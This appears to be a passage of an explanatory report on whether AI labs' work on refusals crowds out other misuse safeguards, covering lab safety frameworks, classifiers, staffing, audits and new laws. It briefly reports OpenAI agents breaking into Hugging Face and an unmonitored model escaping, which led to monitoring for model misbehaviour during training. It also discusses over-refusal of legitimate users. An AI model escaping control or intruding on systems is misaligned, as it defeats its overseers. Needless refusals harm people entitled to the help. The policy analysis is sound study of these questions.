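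What a company should do instead depends on why people leave. If refusals drive them away, fewer false refusals would keep more honest users on services with safeguards. If they leave because they fear detection, closer monitoring of accounts, which critics of refusals often recommend as the better safeguard, would also push misusers towards downloaded models.

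## How labs set priorities, and whether refusals crowd out other work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each offer a leading model through several channels, and at each company the same senior managers choose the safeguards for all of those channels. If refusals crowd out other safeguards anywhere, it's probably inside companies like these. Their safety budgets are mostly private, but all three have published frameworks explaining which dangers they test for before releasing a model.

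### Which risks the frameworks cover

OpenAI is the most explicit about how it chooses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks an AI capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the AI to lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to making the harm possible.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
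- **Net new:** nobody could have done the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a workable way to prevent it once it is under way.

In the April 2025 version, three kinds of capability qualified: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The "Critical" threshold covers new kinds of threat, such as an expert using the model to develop a novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst existing ones. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

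OpenAI's framework doesn't give refusals any special priority. OpenAI can argue that a model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, but it can also rely on monitoring to catch misusers in time, or on giving access only to people it trusts. When it tests how dangerous a model is, it uses a version that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

The framework also applies beyond chatbots, to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and to major changes such as letting customers retrain a model or publishing its weights. A request for help with a nerve agent therefore falls under the same rules in ChatGPT and in a customer's own software.

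Under one clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This makes some sense if people who want to misuse a model would simply switch to the other one, but it also means one careless company can lead another to weaken its safeguards.

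Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes first testing a model without safeguards, then adding protection against misuse only if the model has dangerous abilities. The paper covers only severe harms, on the grounds that a company can't wait for one to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

The companies don't always agree on what belongs in a framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which does cover harmful manipulation, to show how it meets Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

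Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties stricter safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic added filters and tighter security to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It aimed the filters narrowly at those weapons. The high rate of false refusals on protein questions in later Claude models may be a side effect of this kind of priority.

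Companies can also change their frameworks when a model's capabilities outpace them. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company paused some of its training and began rewriting the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release. The rewrite shows that the company can revise its own thresholds under pressure, though it wasn't necessarily an attempt to escape the rules, since OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before reaching this level.

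### Rules for image abuse and fraud

Most of the misuse in public records falls outside these frameworks. The table applies OpenAI's five criteria to three kinds of misuse. The answers are rough judgments, not OpenAI's own.

| Criterion | Help with a bioweapon | Fraud | Fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Severe | Yes | Only if one adds up a great many victims | No, unless psychological harm counts as grave injury |
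| Net new | Yes, for novices | Mostly no | Partly, since a convincing fake used to take skill |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Partly, since banks can recover some of the money | Yes, once the images spread |

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so an episode like Grok's 3 million sexualized images could fall short on severity alone. OpenAI says in the framework that its other safety work covers many risks that don't meet all five.

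OpenAI handles most kinds of misuse through its usage policies. To find child sexual abuse material, it compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images and uses a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, to look for new images. A child safety team reports what it finds. For violence and other illegal activity, OpenAI uses automated detection and can revoke a user's access. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also makes API customers responsible for their own users' compliance.

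The main difference comes before release, when a model that can help a novice make a pathogen triggers a formal requirement for safeguards. The frameworks set no requirement for a model that is good at writing scam messages or undressing people in photos, so protection against those uses depends more on whether a manager thinks the problem is important. The frameworks therefore do prioritize some kinds of misuse over others, but they do so by severity, not by whether outsiders can see the safeguard.

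### Three decisions in autumn 2026

Companies' recent decisions combine refusals with much less visible work. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question looks harmless and nothing suggests violent intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that users of all ages will also get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the same detail is elsewhere online.

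This policy accepts false refusals in advance. A teenager doing a school project may not get an answer when asking how a burglar alarm works. A determined attacker can look up the same facts, so withholding them probably prevents little harm. The policy may do more good by not feeding someone's fascination with past attackers, though that would be hard to measure.

The same announcement said that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and had strengthened the system that estimates whether a user is under 18. That system has to work well for the teen limits to apply to the right people.

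On November 16, OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to vetted organizations through its API. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the classifier on users' uploads and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would have about 480 fewer innocent images to check, leaving more time for other work.

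The classifier is the kind of work that critics of refusals say companies neglect. Almost no ChatGPT user will notice it, and it can protect image tools that OpenAI doesn't own. One early partner, the AI company fal, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. But OpenAI also added a visible warning to ChatGPT that interrupts people who look for abusive material and points them toward help. The company then removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours.

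The third decision was Anthropic's. In late November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that whether someone can use AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the essay as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for slower AI development.

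The pause could cost Anthropic a lot of business, so the company was evidently willing to give up something other than safety work for better filters. Better filters may not mean more refusals, because a filter also improves if it blocks fewer biologists while stopping as many misusers as before.

None of these decisions suggests that a company is improving its refusals and ignoring other safety work. But companies choose what to announce, and they would be unlikely to publicize that a team had lost half its staff.

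### What the staffing and spending data show

To test crowding out directly, researchers would need to know how many people work on refusals, account enforcement and image safeguards, and how those numbers change. None of the three companies seems to publish such a breakdown. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gives no number, and the phrase also covers informing the public and arguing for regulation.

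Reports about staffing are also weak evidence on whether work on refusals crowds out other work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that OpenAI moved the team's people to work on refusals. The tiny size of xAI's safety team and Feffer and colleagues' count of red-teaming papers don't settle the question either, because neither shows what the people involved would have done otherwise.

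The most concrete figure comes from OpenAI, which began monitoring its most capable models much more closely during training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring requires roughly 20% extra computing. Constantin reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The new system watches for misbehavior by the model rather than misuse by customers, but it shows that a safety budget can grow quickly when managers are alarmed. The extra computing is added to training runs, so it doesn't obviously take resources from other safety teams.

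The same is true of Anthropic's pause. These examples weaken the assumption that companies divide a fixed amount of safety effort, though it may still hold for staff. Safeguards are most likely to compete for specialists, because a company can buy computing power or delay a product but can't hire 20 experienced investigators in a week.

### How refusals could take effort from other work

Refusal work probably competes most with other safety work in the weeks before a launch. A company needs to know how its new model answers dangerous questions before releasing it. Account enforcement can seem less urgent, since nobody can misuse a product that isn't out yet. If the same engineers build refusal tests and detection tools, the detection tools are likely to wait, and another launch may come before anyone gets back to them.

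Managers' attention is limited too. A screenshot of an embarrassing chatbot answer can reach the chief executive within hours, while a slow rise in scams through the API may go unnoticed outside the enforcement team. Even if the two problems have separate budgets, the people who could approve more money for enforcement may be preoccupied with the chatbot's answer.

Public benchmarks strengthen this incentive. Outsiders can rank models by how often they refuse terrorist requests, but no public ranking compares how quickly companies find fraud rings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks predicts that people will move towards the task that earns rewards. Newer tests such as *RefusalBench* reduce one part of the problem by penalizing false refusals as well as dangerous answers, but they still reward only the work that shows up in a model's replies.

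These arguments give a plausible explanation of how crowding out could happen. A company's own records could show whether it did. Suppose a company borrows six engineers for two months to tighten its rules on weapons, and the average wait before someone reviews a suspicious account rises from two days to five. If the wait falls again when the engineers return, that would be good evidence of crowding out. If the wait had stayed at two days throughout, the engineers would probably have been taken from other work.

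### How refusals could help other safeguards

Work on refusals can also make other safeguards easier to develop. A developer who wants a model to refuse bioweapon requests has to decide which requests are dangerous, collect examples, and test borderline cases. The same material can train a filter for the API or help investigators search accounts. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI expects this kind of reuse and says that most releases may need few safeguards beyond those it already has.

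Some of this sharing extends to other companies. In March 2026, OpenAI released written safety policies that developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies content (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Developers can therefore use OpenAI's rules to filter content in products that don't run on ChatGPT. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a program through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, and worked with Anthropic and Google to commission guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse.

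Refusals and blocks can also produce leads, as the blocked chikungunya request did for Anthropic's investigators.

How much work on refusals helps with other misuse depends on how similar the problems are. Examples of dangerous biology questions don't help an image tool recognize a photo of a real person or help stop a romance scam. Weapons refusals probably help most with weapons misuse on other channels. A company whose worst problem is fake intimate images still needs people to work on that problem.

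### Why comparing companies doesn't settle it

OpenAI and Google are stricter than xAI about both text and images, but that could be true even if any effort a lab added to refusals reduced its effort on other work by the same amount.

Suppose one company has 100 safety staff, with 60 on refusals and 40 on everything else. A smaller or less careful company has 20, with 12 on refusals and 8 on everything else. The first company has more people on both, so comparing the two hides the tradeoff within each company. If neither hires anyone new, each person who moves to refusals leaves one fewer for everything else.

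The opposite pattern can also mislead, because a company with strict refusals and no image safeguards may have no image tool, as is the case with Anthropic. The useful comparison is of the same company before and after a change in its refusal work, with information about whether its total safety effort also changed.

### Other reasons for uneven protection

Commercial pressure could explain many of the gaps even if work on refusals doesn't crowd out other work. A company may loosen a safeguard because users want the feature it blocks, as OpenAI did with some images of adult bodies. In that case, cutting work on refusals wouldn't bring the safeguard back. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom. Anthropic's decision to hold back products it could have sold is the best evidence against commercial pressure as a complete explanation.

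Commercial pressure helps explain which refusals labs keep. Few paying customers will leave because a teenager can't get practical information about weapons. Refusing security professionals is much more expensive, which may be why both OpenAI and Anthropic have built verification schemes for them.

Concern about liability would lead to slightly different priorities than concern about visibility. A company worried about lawsuits would protect people in every product it controls, especially children and others who could easily win a jury's sympathy, and would want records showing that it acted responsibly. OpenAI's autumn announcements fit this explanation better than visibility alone, because police referrals and image classifiers are useful in court even if users never notice them. Such a company would also do less to prevent misuse of downloaded models, since a victim may have trouble proving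 which company's model was involved.

Companies may also concentrate on weapons because they think weapons could kill the most people, as their frameworks suggest. This motive is hard to distinguish from a concern with visibility, since both would lead to strict refusals on biology. But a company that cares about severity should also spend heavily on hidden protections against the same danger, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, while one that cares mainly about appearances would be tempted to skimp on them.

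### The dispute over catastrophic and everyday harms

Some critics agree that severity drives the priorities but consider that a mistake. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues that a small group of philanthropic funders has concentrated AI safety money on low-probability catastrophes, such as AI escaping human control. Meanwhile, people already use AI for fraud, radicalization and child sexual exploitation. Hadley thinks the focus on catastrophes reverses the usual problem in risk management, where experts struggle to make anyone care about rare disasters.

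Hadley's complaint is different from the one about refusals. Some refusals, such as those on pathogens, are meant to prevent a catastrophe, while others, such as refusing to help plan a stabbing, concern everyday harms. If Hadley is right, the first kind may have too much support and the second too little. Hadley's evidence also concerns philanthropic funding, so it doesn't show how companies divide their own money.

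Hadley added that if AI companies really believed in these catastrophes, they would stop or propose a way to slow down together, and that they had done neither. That criticism was fair in mid-2026 but is now out of date, because Amodei called for a slowdown in September and Anthropic delayed its training in November. One can still argue that a six-week delay is far too short for a danger of that size.

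The best reply to Hadley is that a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a large number of smaller ones. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI creates a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people:

expected deaths per year = 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

Tech Against Terrorism has linked AI-assisted attacks to just over 70 deaths in total, so on this estimate the catastrophe deserves far more attention than those attacks. But the argument depends on the yearly chance of the catastrophe, which nobody knows to within a factor of 100. If that chance is 0.001%, the expected number of deaths falls to 10.

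Ten years without the attack would be almost no evidence about which estimate is right. The chance of getting through a decade without one is about 99% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and about 99.99% if it is 0.001%. Tests of how much models can help a novice are more informative, which is a good reason for the frameworks to rely on them.

Expected deaths also measure the size of a problem, not how much good another team would do. Suppose a new team could reduce the chance of the catastrophe by 1% of its current level. That would save 10 lives a year on the higher estimate and 0.1 on the lower one. If the same team could instead save two lives a year by finding people planning ordinary attacks, the right choice would depend on which estimate one believed. Fraud and image abuse are even harder to compare because most of the harm they cause isn't death.

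A company that is unsure whether to prioritize catastrophic risks or everyday misuse should probably work on both, especially where a modest effort against everyday misuse would help a lot. The severity of catastrophes justifies a large budget for preventing them, but it doesn't justify leaving an image tool without basic safeguards that a few engineers could build.

### Making unseen work easier to check

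If outsiders reward only what they can see, one remedy is to let them see more. OpenAI began a trial of this on November 16, 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules cover interviews with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Amodei wants the law to require something similar, and his proposed principles for legislation include evaluators with "employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

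People with that access could find out things that a tester with an API account can't, such as how long suspicious accounts wait for review, whether the API has the same filters as the chatbot, and where the engineers for a new refusal policy came from. The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that the company must agree to the terms and can decide not to repeat it.

Companies could also publish more useful figures. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals. If its staff found 250 serious threats and referred 200, the system may work well, but if they found 20,000, the public would want to know what happened to the rest. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention in early 2027. The report would be much more informative if it gave the number of accounts flagged, reviewed,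 closed and referred, and estimated how many dangerous users the company missed.

Tests should cover every channel. A tester could try the same kinds of misuse through a company's chatbot, image tool and API, and on any model it publishes for download. The tester could then report each result separately, so that a good chatbot score no longer distracts from a bad image tool. Outside auditors could check account enforcement by running the test in which people pose as scammers.

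Any new measure creates its own incentives. A company that wants to report many closed accounts can close innocent users' accounts, so auditors would need to count mistakes too, as the better refusal benchmarks already do.

### What the law now requires

Several governments have begun to require disclosure, though mainly about severe risks. The table summarizes the position in early December 2026.

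| Place | When it applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | From January 1, 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
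| Illinois (SB 315) | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| European Union (AI Act) | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 | Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. European fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, according to an August 2026 report by The Next Web.

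Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits could reveal whether a company follows its own framework, but are less likely to reveal neglect of something the framework never mentions.

Much of the new law has that limitation. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A wave of fake nudes or thousands of separate scams would not normally qualify. The EU's ban on AI tools that make intimate images without consent fills part of the gap by requiring safeguards on the image tools. None of the rules in the table requires a company to tell the public how many people it catches using its API for fraud, or to estimate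 how many it misses.
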